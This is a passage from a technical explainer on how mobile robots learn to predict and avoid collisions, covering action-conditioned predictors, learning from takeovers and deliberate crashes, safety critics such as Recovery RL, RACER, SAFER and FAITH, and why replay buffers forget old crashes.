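| 0 | (no collision) | 99% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 1.4 seconds | 83% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 seconds | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | the next step | 17% | 1% |

If the predictions were exactly right, a robot driving straight at a wall would hit it on fewer than one approach in a thousand, because it would have to go forward on all of the last ten steps, with less than an even chance of doing so on each.

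Under this rule, the robot always has some chance of stepping forward until it touches something, so the data keep covering the target policy. But the ratios grow as the robot gets better at avoiding walls. With a prediction of 1, a forward step has a ratio of 6 if the robot was already going forward and about 126 if it has just turned, compared with 1.11 in Rafiee's experiment. Rafiee did not test this high-variance case. Albach and colleagues published no results with the code, so they have not reported how many bumps the robot needed before it began to turn away in time, or whether it kept doing so.

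## Predicting the outcome of each possible manoeuvre

An *action-conditioned predictor* estimates the chance of a collision for any planned series of steering and speed commands, so a robot can compare thousands of manoeuvres before it starts one. A forecast of what happens if the robot keeps going forward can show when to turn, but not which way or how sharply. Gregory Kahn and his co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, developed action-conditioned predictors between 2017 and 2020. Some navigation systems from 2025 and 2026 still use them, but get most of their examples of failure without crashing a real robot.

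### From a camera image to a plan

The predictor is a neural network with two inputs, the current camera image and a list of commands for the next H steps:

[p(1), p(2), …, p(H)] = f(image, a(1), a(2), …, a(H))

Here a(h) is the planned command at step h, and p(h) is the predicted probability of a collision at that step. The first part of the network condenses the image into a short list of numbers. The second part starts from those numbers, takes in the commands one at a time and outputs a probability after each. From the same image of a wall, the network can therefore predict a high risk for driving straight on and a low one for turning left.

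The network trains on overlapping stretches of H steps cut from the recorded drives. Each stretch contains an image, the commands the robot carried out next, and a record of whether it collided. If H is 12, a single crash appears in up to 12 stretches, each starting at a different distance from the obstacle.

A planner then uses the network to choose a manoeuvre. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), the planner generates 8,192 random variations of its previous plan, and the network scores each one. The planner then averages the variations, giving far more weight to those with the best scores. The robot carries out only the first command of the averaged plan, takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this cycle *model predictive control*.

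### Why the data can come from another policy

In an action-conditioned predictor, a list of commands replaces the target policy of a general value function. "Go forward for three seconds" specifies every action, so a recorded stretch of going forward is evidence about that manoeuvre regardless of who was driving, and a stretch where the driver turned away is evidence about turning. The program doesn't need to reweight the data, so it can learn without importance sampling ratios or the probabilities of the driver's actions.

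To learn from off-policy data, the network must be given every action up to the event it predicts. *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2018) compares its network with an earlier one by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun, which predicted distant events from the next action alone. Those events also depended on later actions chosen by the policy, so the earlier network had to learn on-policy.

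Rare manoeuvres are still rare in the data after the ratios are dropped. If the behaviour policy goes forward half the time, only one 12-step stretch in 4,096 is all forward. A learner that used ratios would multiply that stretch's weight by 4,096. The predictor weights it the same as any other stretch and makes up for the missing data by learning from similar ones, such as ten forward steps followed by a turn. This removes the noise caused by the ratios, but the forecast's accuracy now depends on how well the network generalises between similar manoeuvres.

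The labels are recorded outcomes, not other predictions, so the program does not bootstrap and its estimates cannot diverge in the way described earlier. But the network learns nothing about events beyond its last step, a limitation that Kahn and his co-authors acknowledge. Their radio-controlled car drove at half a metre per second and planned 12 steps of a quarter of a second each, so it looked only 1.5 metres ahead.

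The data must also contain collisions or a substitute for them, because a network trained only on safe driving would learn to predict "no collision" for every plan.

### When the driver sees more than the network

A driver's data can give the network the wrong risk if the driver reacts to something the input image doesn't show. Suppose a parked van hides a side street, and a cyclist comes out on half of all approaches. The camera image at the start of each stretch shows only the van. The driver brakes 19 times out of 20 when a cyclist appears and otherwise drives on. In 40 approaches, the driver will drive on 20 times with a clear road and once into a cyclist. One of these 21 stretches of driving on ends in a crash, so the network learns a risk of about 5%. The true risk of driving on whether or not a cyclist appears is 50%, and more data from the same driver will not correct the estimate.

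*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates this error with a visitor to a forest who is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy is worth 1 and hugging the grizzly −0.5, so visiting the forest and hugging whatever appears is worth 0.25 on average. If past visitors hugged only teddies, a model given only the planned actions will value this plan at nearly 1. An agent using the model will then choose the forest over staying at home, which is worth 0.6.

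Importance sampling ratios would correct the forecast for the van. The driver had a 1 in 20 chance of driving on when the cyclist appeared, so the crash would count 20 times, giving 20 crashes in 40 approaches, which is the correct 50%. Unlike the list of commands, the ratios can correct the forecast when the driver reacts to something the network never sees. Rezende and his co-authors point out another drawback of ratios, that engineers must refit the model for every new policy. They propose recording an intermediate quantity from the behaviour policy's calculations, one that carries all the influence of its observations on its actions, and including it in the model. Like the ratios, this method cannot use data from human drivers.

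Another remedy is to choose the commands without looking at the surroundings. Rezende and colleagues consider this impractical in complex environments because the robot would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations, but Kahn and his co-authors did something close to it in their largest experiment.

Even a correct forecast can be too pessimistic. The 50% applies to a car that keeps driving whatever appears, but a car that replans every quarter of a second could brake when it sees the cyclist. In the forest, the best fixed plan is worth 0.25, while a visitor who looks before choosing can get 0.5.

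### Making the early crashes slow ones

In 2017, Kahn and colleagues introduced the first of the Berkeley predictors and proposed that a robot should have its first collisions at low speed. Their planner needs an estimate of how uncertain the network's predictions are. A single network can make a confident prediction about a view unlike anything in its training data, so they trained several, each on a different random resample of the recordings. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar views and different for unfamiliar ones. Kahn and colleagues also used *dropout*, switching off random parts of each network during prediction, which gives a further spread of predictions with little extra computation.

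The planner uses both the average answer and the spread:

P = L(m + λs), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

Each network puts out a score, and L converts scores into probabilities. The average score is m, its standard deviation is s, and λ sets how cautious the robot should be. If the average score is −3, the plain estimate of the collision risk is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 2, the cautious estimate is 27% for λ = 1 and 73% for λ = 2. The cost of a plan is then

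cost = task cost + P × c × speed²

where c is a constant. Slowing from 1.6 to 0.4 metres per second cuts the collision term to a sixteenth, so in unfamiliar surroundings the cheapest plan is usually a slow one. As the recordings accumulate, the networks come to agree, the spread shrinks and faster plans become cheaper.

The best test of whether the disagreement mattered was a simulated drone flying past a pillar. With λ = 0, the drone approached its target speed of 0.5 metres per second but crashed at high speed during training. Raising λ made the crashes slower, but raising it too far kept the drone from reaching its target speed. Kahn and colleagues then replaced the disagreement with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer only by greatly reducing performance. Increasing the penalty c did not help either when the planner ignored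 uncertainty, because if the network wrongly predicts a near-zero risk for an unfamiliar plan, multiplying that risk by a larger penalty still gives a value near zero.

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around a single obstacle, aiming for 1.6 metres per second. It saw only a 16 by 16 pixel greyscale image, and its planner chose among 190 straight paths at different angles and speeds. Training began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. In each of five rounds, the drone then made five flights from each of four starting positions. Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, the version with λ = 2 had "substantially fewer collisions", especially fast ones, than the version with λ = 0, but it took longer to approach the target speed and ended below its best possible performance.

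A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, to protect the drone, and the program recorded each takeover as a collision. The drone results therefore partly measure how often the pilot expected a crash. Collisions were measured more directly with the radio-controlled car, which could hit obstacles at full speed and had switches on its front to register contact. Its target speed was 1.2 metres per second, and it chose among 49 curved paths and started without any human demonstrations. The tentative figure of 13% fewer fast crashes comes from this experiment.

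This method depends on the spread. Kahn and colleagues warn that if the spread is too small in a dangerous place, the robot may crash at high speed, and that if it is too large everywhere, the robot will be "perpetually scared" and never learn to go faster. RACER, a later system for fast driving, applies similar caution to estimates of the value of individual actions.

### Changing the task without new data

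The next version predicted a separate collision probability for each step. In *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used it to train a radio-controlled car from scratch in a university building. The car steered using only a camera and learned from four hours of driving on its own.

The 2018 network could predict outcomes of each plan such as collisions, the car's heading and how much of the view a door would fill. An operator could then combine these predictions into a new task without retraining. The car gathered 11 hours of data while its only goal was to avoid collisions. In the test, the car had to drive a 75-metre loop in the same building, following directions at five intersections. It completed four of five attempts without a crash. Q-learning, the standard method, learns a value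 for each single action by bootstrapping. A version of it trained on the same data crashed on every attempt, after about 5% of the route.

In a simulated city, Kahn and colleagues used 800,000 data points gathered by Q-learning, to give Q-learning the best chance. Their predictor avoided a crash on 73% of the test drives, compared with 7% for one form of Q-learning and none for another. But when avoiding collisions was the only goal, both the predictor and Q-learning drove down a straight hallway every time without crashing. The comparison is good evidence that the predictor handles a change of task better, but weak evidence that it predicts collisions better.

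### Random driving outdoors

BADGR, the Berkeley Autonomous Driving Ground Robot, is a 17 kg Jackal that learned to drive outdoors from its own random movements. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a program choose the robot's commands without using the camera. The program kept each command close to the previous one, because independent random commands would mostly have cancelled out and sent the robot straight ahead. As a result, the data included long turns and sustained straight runs, which are the manoeuvres a planner later needs to compare. Training on a fixed set of recordings like this is a form of offline reinforcement learning.

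The robot labelled its own data. A motion sensor marked the ground as bumpy when the robot rocked more than a set amount. Off-road, the same sensor registered a collision when the robot's motion suddenly dropped, as if something had blocked its way. In urban areas, the robot counted a collision as soon as its LIDAR, a laser scanner, detected an obstacle nearby, because Kahn and his co-authors wanted to avoid damaging property. After either kind of collision, the robot backed up, turned and continued. Occasionally it flipped over and a person had to put it back on its wheels.

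Of the 42 hours of data, 34 came from urban areas, so for collisions the network mostly learned to predict when the laser scanner would report an obstacle. Like the sensor threshold in the Horde experiment, this reduces the need for crashes and has the same limitation. The paper doesn't report how many physical contacts occurred.

For the urban test, each method made five runs from each of five starting positions towards a goal given only as GPS coordinates.

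| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Average bumpiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BADGR | 25 of 25 | 8.7 |
| BADGR, ignoring bumps | 25 of 25 | 15.0 |
| Conventional planner with LIDAR | 25 of 25 | 13.3 |
| Driving straight at the goal | 5 of 25 | – |

The conventional planner avoided obstacles as reliably as BADGR without any training, but BADGR had the advantage of keeping to the paved paths, which nobody had labelled for it. Off-road, the laser scanner registered tall grass as an obstacle, so the conventional planner sometimes turned on the spot and gave up. BADGR almost always reached the goal because it had driven through such grass before and learned that it was harmless, which the scanner could not measure.

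BADGR's predictions did not always transfer to new environments. In one unfamiliar area, the robot collided on every trial. It succeeded on every trial after its network was trained on the earlier data plus three hours of random driving in that area, while a network trained on the three hours alone still mostly failed. The robot navigated three other new environments without extra data. None of the tests included moving pedestrians or cars. Kahn and his co-authors expected it to be difficult to collect data around other road users because they react to the robot.

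### Takeovers in place of crashes

Companies that test autonomous vehicles usually have a person ready to take control, and they record each takeover, or *disengagement*. In LaND ("learning to navigate from disengagements"), Kahn and colleagues used such records as labels. A person with a remote control followed a Jackal along pavements and took over when it had failed or was about to fail. A failure meant hitting an obstacle or entering the street or a driveway. The person then steered the robot back onto the pavement and let it continue.

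The data covered 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with a reading every half metre, and included 1,926 takeovers. There was one takeover every nine metres, or every 11 seconds, partly because weaker methods also drove the robot during data collection. The predictor was almost the same as BADGR's, but it predicted the chance of a takeover instead of the chance of a collision.

Kahn and colleagues compared LaND with two other methods trained on the same data. The first, *behavioural cloning*, copies the recorded steering and, in this test, left out data from within two metres of a takeover. The second was their reconstruction of a reinforcement learning method by Alex Kendall and colleagues, with a penalty of −1 for each takeover. On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot travelled 87.5 m between takeovers with LaND, 13.4 m with behavioural cloning and 2.0 m with the reinforcement learning method.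 The reconstruction was imperfect because the original method relied on adding random variation while gathering data, so the 2.0 m figure probably understates how well the original would perform.

LaND also improved with practice. On another 1.3 km of pavement, the robot averaged 101.2 m between takeovers. After further training on the data from that drive, it averaged 218.3 m on the same stretch. These averages correspond to only about 13 takeovers before the further training and six after. The second drive also repeated a route that was already in the training data.

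A takeover does much less harm than a crash, but it is a different event. Suppose a supervisor always takes over when the robot comes within half a metre of a parked bicycle, and one in five of those approaches would have ended in contact. The network learns to predict a takeover with a probability near 1, although the probability of a collision is 0.2. If the supervisor waited until the last ten centimetres, the network would learn a different probability from the same views. Its predictions depend on when the supervisor steps in, and a danger that the supervisor overlooks gets no label unless the robot hits something.

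More data of this kind cannot reveal the true risk, because each takeover prevents us from seeing what would have happened without it. LaND also fills in the missing steps after each takeover with random commands and labels them all as failures, so the network cannot learn that a sharp turn could have saved the robot. The test counts takeovers too, so a robot can score well by driving as its supervisor likes, even if the supervisor misjudges danger.

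The training method distorts the probabilities further. Half of each training batch consists of stretches that end in a takeover, to give the network enough examples of them. If only a tenth of the recorded stretches ended that way, a plan with a true takeover risk of 10% would get a forecast of about 50%. This does little harm to a planner that only ranks plans, but an engineer could not compare the forecast directly with a limit on acceptable risk.

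Finally, someone has to watch the robot the whole time, which Kahn and colleagues call "both tedious and costly". They suggest the robot could ask for supervision only when it is uncertain.

### Crashing on purpose

Gandhi and colleagues took the opposite approach and deliberately crashed a drone 11,500 times, once every 12.5 seconds of flight. The drone picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something, so it learned on-policy about a single manoeuvre. After a first round, they let the trained network steer and collected the crashes it still had, which showed where its predictions were wrong.

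Their network takes no commands as input and estimates only whether flying straight is safe. To choose a direction, the drone applies the same network to the left part, the right part and the whole of the camera image. If the way ahead looks unsafe, it turns towards the side that looks safer. This method is much simpler than scoring thousands of plans, but it cannot distinguish a gentle turn from a sharp one or a slow approach from a fast one.

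Training on crashes helped most where other ways of judging distance failed. At the corner with glass doors, the crash-trained drone flew 28 m before a collision, compared with 3 m for a drone steering by depth estimated by a network from the camera image. In a hallway cluttered with chairs, the crash-trained drone flew 87 m on average, compared with 26 m for the depth method and 69 m for human pilots. An attentive person could also have supplied labels for the glass by taking over the controls, but a laser scanner might not have, since its beam can pass through glass.

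### Navigation models in 2025 and 2026

Current systems get much of their information about collisions from geometry. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes the same inputs as Kahn's predictor, recent images and a planned series of commands, but predicts how close the robot will come to the nearest obstacle. During training, a program computes the correct distance by tracing the planned path through a laser scan and measuring the smallest gap, including for paths the robot never drove. One scan can therefore label many manoeuvres, including some that would end in a wall, without the robot crashing.

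This avoids the coverage condition, because the label for an action no longer depends on anyone having tried it. The program must be able to calculate where the commands would take the robot, and the scan must show every real obstacle. Tall grass and glass would cause the same errors as before, and measuring a gap in a still scan doesn't account for a pedestrian who steps into it.

The network predicts a range of likely gaps, and the planner penalises plans that are likely to bring the robot too close too quickly. In a corridor, the robot collided on 4% of runs at an average of 0.80 metres per second. FlowNav, which imitates human driving and has no explicit collision model, collided on 50%. In three other comparisons, the new system collided on 0% to 7% of runs and MonoMPC, an earlier planner, on 23% to 70%. MonoMPC also predicts gaps, so the improvement over it must come from other changes,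 such as the memory of earlier images, which helps with obstacles that have left the camera's view.

Other systems learn from simulated failures. In *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025), Roth, Frey and colleagues trained a network to predict a four-legged robot's path and risk of failure for each planned series of commands. The falls and collisions came from simulation; in the real data, an expert guided the robot along safe routes. *SIGN* (2025) describes a drone whose collision predictor, also trained in a simulator, corrects the steering only when the drone is in danger.

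Large pretrained navigation models usually learn by imitating recorded routes. Han, Kim and Kim (2026), in *DevGRU*, attribute the models' frequent indoor collisions partly to these recordings being mostly free of collisions. *CARE* (2025) adds a separate safeguard that steers pretrained models away from nearby obstacles without further training. Han and colleagues instead collected data from real collisions. They trained a first version on about 10,000 safe samples, let it drive and recorded where it collided. They then calculated the path it should have taken and added about 10,000 of these corrected samples to the training data.

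The robot here learns from collisions how to act, not how to estimate the chance of a crash. On two test routes, adding the collision data raised a score that combines success with directness from 0.25 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect and a run with a collision scores 0. A method for correcting errors in the robot's estimated position raised it further to 0.73. On nine other routes, the full system scored 0.80, compared with 0.60 for NavDP, the best of the other models, and 0.15 or less for the pretrained models ViNT and NoMaD. Han and colleagues' system used a depth camera, while ViNT and NoMaD used only colour images, so the test on two routes is better evidence for the value of the collision data.

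A model trained to follow routes might also have learned something about danger that a safeguard could use. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested this with simulated robots that follow written directions. It scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen decision that leads to a collision above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. Signals from the models' own outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, and for some models a higher signal meant a collision was less likely. Depth measurements scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on one of the two sets of routes. The robot's recent movements scored higher still, up to 0.98, but mainly because a robot that is already stuck against something tends to hit it again, and predicting the first contact required geometric information such as depth.

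## Risk estimates that restrain a robot while it learns

An action-conditioned predictor estimates risk only up to the last command in a plan, and its estimate applies only if the robot finishes the plan whatever happens. A *safety critic* avoids both limitations by estimating the discounted chance of a future failure if the robot takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Before each step, the robot's program can reject any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold, even while the robot is still learning its task.

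### How a safety critic learns

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write the critic's estimate as

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

The term c is 1 if the state s is a failure, such as contact with a wall, and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The risk is 1 if the robot has already failed, and otherwise it is the discounted risk of taking a′ in s′. Like the discounted collision value described earlier, this risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen.

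The program keeps past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly. For each stored step, it works out what the policy would do in the next state, uses the critic's estimate for that action to compute the right-hand side of the formula, and moves the old estimate towards the result. The steps can come from any driver, because the critic takes the recorded action as an input and the policy being evaluated chooses the next action. The program therefore needs neither importance sampling ratios nor the driver's probabilities. However, it combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and a neural network, and learning can diverge when all three are used together. Programs usually take the next estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network, which makes learning more stable but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

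Take again the robot that approaches a wall through the positions far, middle and near, but suppose that in each position its policy goes forward or turns away with equal probability. Turning is always safe, and γ is 0.9. The risks of going forward are then:

- from near: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- from middle: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405
- from far: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.18

With a limit of 0.3, the program blocks forward moves from near and middle. Blocking them changes the policy that the estimates describe. If the robot always turns at near, it runs no risk by going there, so the estimate for middle should fall to 0. The program can learn this from stored steps, without sending the robot to the wall again. The estimate for near stays at 0.9, because going forward from there leads straight to contact whatever the policy does afterwards, so the program ends up blocking only the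 forward move from near.

A critic can also learn how much room the robot needs. If turning at near clipped the wall 40% of the time, the risk of turning there would be 0.36. Going forward from middle would then have a risk of 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32, so the program would turn the robot away one position earlier.

### Refusing an action or handing over control

In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the robot draws several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the limit, and chooses among the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one. In the paper's experiments, this fallback usually steadied the robot but left it earning little reward for the rest of the run.

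Thananjeyan and colleagues hand control to a separate *recovery policy*, which learns to take the actions with the lowest estimated risk, while the task policy learns only to do the task. When the recovery policy steps in, the program records the outcome under the action the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot, the task policy learns that its proposal leads away from the goal. Without this relabelling, a simulated robot arm rarely completed its task of lifting one block without toppling others. The critic instead trains on the action the robot actually took.

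Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its successes divided by its failures during training, with 1 added to both counts. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method on six simulated tasks. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which used an overhead camera to guide its arm to within 2 mm of a target point without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on this task, with three runs per method.

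In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a robot could call a person instead of switching to the recovery policy. It also means that better predictions alone would not have prevented many of the remaining failures, since the robot needed an earlier warning or better recovery actions.

### Where the first failures come from

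Like an action-conditioned predictor, a safety critic needs failures in its data before it can prevent any.

*Recovery RL* gets examples of failure from demonstrations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers started the robot in various places and drove it toward the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting task, about 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Skipping pretraining on the demonstrations hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once training had begun. The published scores don't count the demonstrated failures, so readers can't tell from them whether the total number of failures fell. But a person can stage a failure slowly and under supervision, so it may do less damage than an unplanned one.

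Srinivasan and colleagues let the robot fail where failure is tolerable, for example in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by. The robot learns the critic and an easier version of its task there, then uses both when learning the harder version. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. While learning the faster pace, it fell about 5% of the time, and a robot prepared in the same way but without a critic fell about three times as often. In another test, where a simulated hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced the number of drops, but the hand without one ended up better at the task.

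Old data caused problems in the first stage because the training objective takes the next action from the recorded drive. In the example with the wall, half of the early drives went forward from near. Training on those records would keep the estimated risk of going forward from middle at 0.405, and the robot would stay two steps from the wall when one step would be enough. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent drives, in which the program was already rejecting risky actions.

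They also prove that the robot stays within its risk limit throughout the second stage, but the proof relies on demanding assumptions. The critic must be accurate, some safe action must always exist, and each step's probability of leading to a failure must be either zero or at least the limit. The first stage must also cover every state and action that comes up later. A car could hardly meet this last condition without already having driven in the traffic it is preparing for.

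Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, separate the two stages further. They train a policy in simulation solely to avoid mistakes, freeze it, and let it override a second policy that explores. They argue that this can work in new places because a robot's physics is usually the same everywhere. This argument is more convincing for keeping a drone in the air, one of their simulated tests, than for avoiding walls, which differ from place to place.

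A third answer is to overestimate risk on purpose. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the critic's errors can be as large as 0.15. The critic could estimate a risk of 0.25 for an action whose true risk is 0.4, and the robot would take it. Adding 0.15 to every estimate prevents this, but the robot may then reject an action whose true risk is only 0.1. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a deliberately pessimistic critic and prove an upper bound on the likelihood of a catastrophic failure in every round of training. They also analyse how greater safety slows the policy's improvement.

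None of these methods reduces the number of failures needed to measure how dangerous a step is. Demonstrations and safe settings move the failures to where they do less harm, and pessimism lets the robot use a rougher measurement.

### RACER: slow until the predictions agree

Small cars can also start slowly and speed up as they learn, without demonstrations of failure. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used this approach to teach a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. It has no separate safety critic. A crash or rollover ends the run and all further reward, so it results in a low return.

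An ordinary value estimate is an average, so it barely changes if a fast turn occasionally flips the car. RACER's critics instead predict the whole distribution of returns, divided into bins. The system trains several critics independently, as Kahn and colleagues did with their collision predictors, and pools their distributions. The driving policy then maximises the average of the worst outcomes, typically the worst 10%. This average is called *conditional value at risk*.

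Suppose there are five critics. Four predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of 0, so its average is 9, but the average of its worst tenth is 0. Taking the average of each critic's worst tenth and then averaging the five results would give 8. Pooling therefore gives more weight to one critic that disagrees with the rest. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one critic had predicted the danger. The average return stayed high, while the worst-outcome value dropped at once.

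The critics' predictions differ most for actions that are rare in the data, so the policy avoids those as well. To strengthen this effect, RACER trains the critics to give widely spread predictions for speeds above the current speed limit.

The speed limit starts low, and the program repeatedly adjusts it to improve the worst-outcome value. While the critics' predictions for higher speeds disagree, raising the limit would worsen that value, so the limit does not change. It rises once their predictions for slightly higher speeds are favorable and agree.

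The simulated car drove for 250,000 steps on flat or bumpy ground, with five runs per method. The failures in the table are rollovers, and the speeds are in metres per second at the end of training.

| Method | Failures, flat | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard off-policy learner | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
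| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER, ignoring lack of data | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER, no rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER cut failures by about three quarters without slowing the car. Each reduced version still had fewer than half the failures of the standard learner, so the focus on the worst outcomes probably accounts for much of the benefit. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the final policy may also be better because the critics use less of their capacity to represent crashes.

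The ordinary safety critic was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to learn from scratch. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their critic for a robot that has already experienced failures in a safe setting. The result shows that such a critic helps little without that preparation, but it does not show that safety critics are ineffective in general.

Using RACER, the real car learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors. It failed twice during training, compared with four times for a standard learner. None of its failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two of the standard learner's. It also finished faster, averaging 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. The failure counts are too small to prove much. If the two methods were equally prone to failure, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time, and neither of the two fast ones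 a quarter of the time. The simulation is much stronger evidence, but its failures were rollovers, not collisions. The real car's inputs were its own motion and the direction of the next checkpoints, so it couldn't learn to recognise an obstacle by sight.

Stachowicz and Levine note that RACER needs some actions that are known to be safe from the start, such as driving slowly. RACER reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them, and the researchers say a full-size autonomous car would need a true safety constraint. Performance dropped sharply when the policy was too cautious, considering only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer.

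### SAFER: learning from the emergency brake

A robot with a reliable emergency brake can learn from the times the brake comes on instead of from crashes. In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) did this with a self-balancing robot in a real office. The robot had a laser scanner, and ultrasonic sensors to detect glass. If it would hit something on its current path within the time it needed to stop, it braked as hard as it could. If it would hit something later than that but within twice that time, a learned policy corrected the driver's command.

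The policy received a large penalty for each emergency stop and smaller ones for driving slowly, passing close to obstacles and departing from the driver's command. It learned off-policy from drives in which a person followed set routes or tried to crash the robot. In use, the robot looked for the best command within a small range around the policy's suggestion, checking 25 commands compared with 2,500 for a conventional search.

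Srouji and his co-authors tested the system in a part of the office that was not in the training data. An experienced driver followed set routes for an hour with each version.

| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collision avoidance | 14 | – | 0.47 |
| Emergency brake only | 4 | 27 | 0.31 |
| Brake and conventional search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 |
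| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 |
| SAFER (brake, learned policy and small search) | 1 | 3 | 0.51 |

When the driver spent ten minutes trying to crash the robot, it had no collisions with SAFER, two with the conventional search and five with the brake alone. In 30 trials with a person walking straight at the robot, it hit the person once with SAFER and three times with the conventional search.

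The test clearly supports some form of avoidance, but a difference of one or two collisions can't establish that SAFER is better than the conventional search. The learned policy on its own had one more collision than the search. Srouji and colleagues write that their approach minimises crashes during training, but they give no count. Some collisions happened despite the brake, and when the sensors miss an obstacle, there is no emergency stop to learn from. The system treats all obstacles as stationary, which makes moving people harder to avoid.

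### Why old crashes come back

A robot that has learned to avoid crashes can start crashing again because few crashes remain in its training data. A replay buffer usually has a fixed size, so new steps replace old ones. Suppose it holds 100,000 steps and the robot at first crashes once every 100 steps. The buffer then contains 1,000 crashes, and a training batch of 256 steps includes two or three. If the robot improves to one crash in 50,000 steps, the buffer eventually contains two crashes, and only about one batch in 200 includes either.

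Because a neural network shares its weights among all actions, training on safe steps can also lower the risk estimates for dangerous ones. Once those estimates fall below the limit, the program stops blocking the dangerous actions and the robot crashes again. Srinivasan and colleagues use a small buffer of recent drives to keep their critic from overestimating risk, but the buffer would make this problem worse if the critic kept learning. They stop updating the critic after the first stage, so it can't forget the dangers it has learned, but it also can't learn about new ones.

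Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) proposed an early remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. After each catastrophe, the program copies the last few states into a danger buffer. It puts states further from any catastrophe into a safe buffer. A second network, the *fear model*, learns to tell the two kinds apart. The program then subtracts a multiple of the fear model's output from the value that the main network is learning. This penalty continues to steer the main network away from danger even when its own training batches contain no catastrophes.

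The number of states to copy is a fixed setting called the *fear radius*. With a radius of two, one crash into the wall would mark near, middle and far as dangerous, although the robot could still have turned away at any of them. A safety critic can distinguish these cases because it accounts for what the robot would do next.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also keeps failures in a separate buffer and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. Its critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over the next half second. With the critic correcting its actions, the robot completed more runs than a standard one when the researchers pushed it or disturbed its movements. The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the separate buffer. Drawing a fixed share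 of failures also inflates the predicted risks, as it did in LaND.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, keep old failures and near misses in one large replay buffer. To avoid the pessimism that old data can cause, their critic predicts the worst harm that the robot would suffer if it responded as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Here h(s) measures harm in the current state and is positive when part of the robot is inside a protected area. Because the formula uses the best next action, reckless drives in the buffer don't make a position look worse than it is. In the wall example, going forward from middle is safe because the robot can still turn at near, whatever earlier drivers did there.

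A backup policy learns the best response, and a correcting network changes the task policy's action only as much as needed to keep the predicted harm within the limit. If no action would keep it within the limit, the correcting network favours the least harmful one. The critic, the backup policy and the correcting network learn off-policy, while the task policy learns on-policy from the corrected drives.

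In a simulated task in which a car drives in a circle, FAITH had no violations in three training runs, and every other method had some. A simulated humanoid had to walk without entering protected areas. It succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 trials with FAITH and 80.37% without any safety measure. With FAITH, it kept 97% of its task performance. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, the success rates fell to 85.45% with FAITH and 21.53% without any safety measure.

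During training, FAITH occasionally lets the backup policy take over, to collect data on how escapes turn out. Without this data, the share of safe drives fell from 100% to 97.7% for the car and to 83.9% in a simpler problem with one moving point, where results varied widely between runs. This supports collecting data near the edge of danger, but it doesn't test the effect of discarding old failures. Zhang and colleagues also ran the policies on a real humanoid next to a stack of boxes, but reported no safety statistics. The reported results are for the finished policies, so they don't show how many violations occurred during training.

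### Evidence from robot arms

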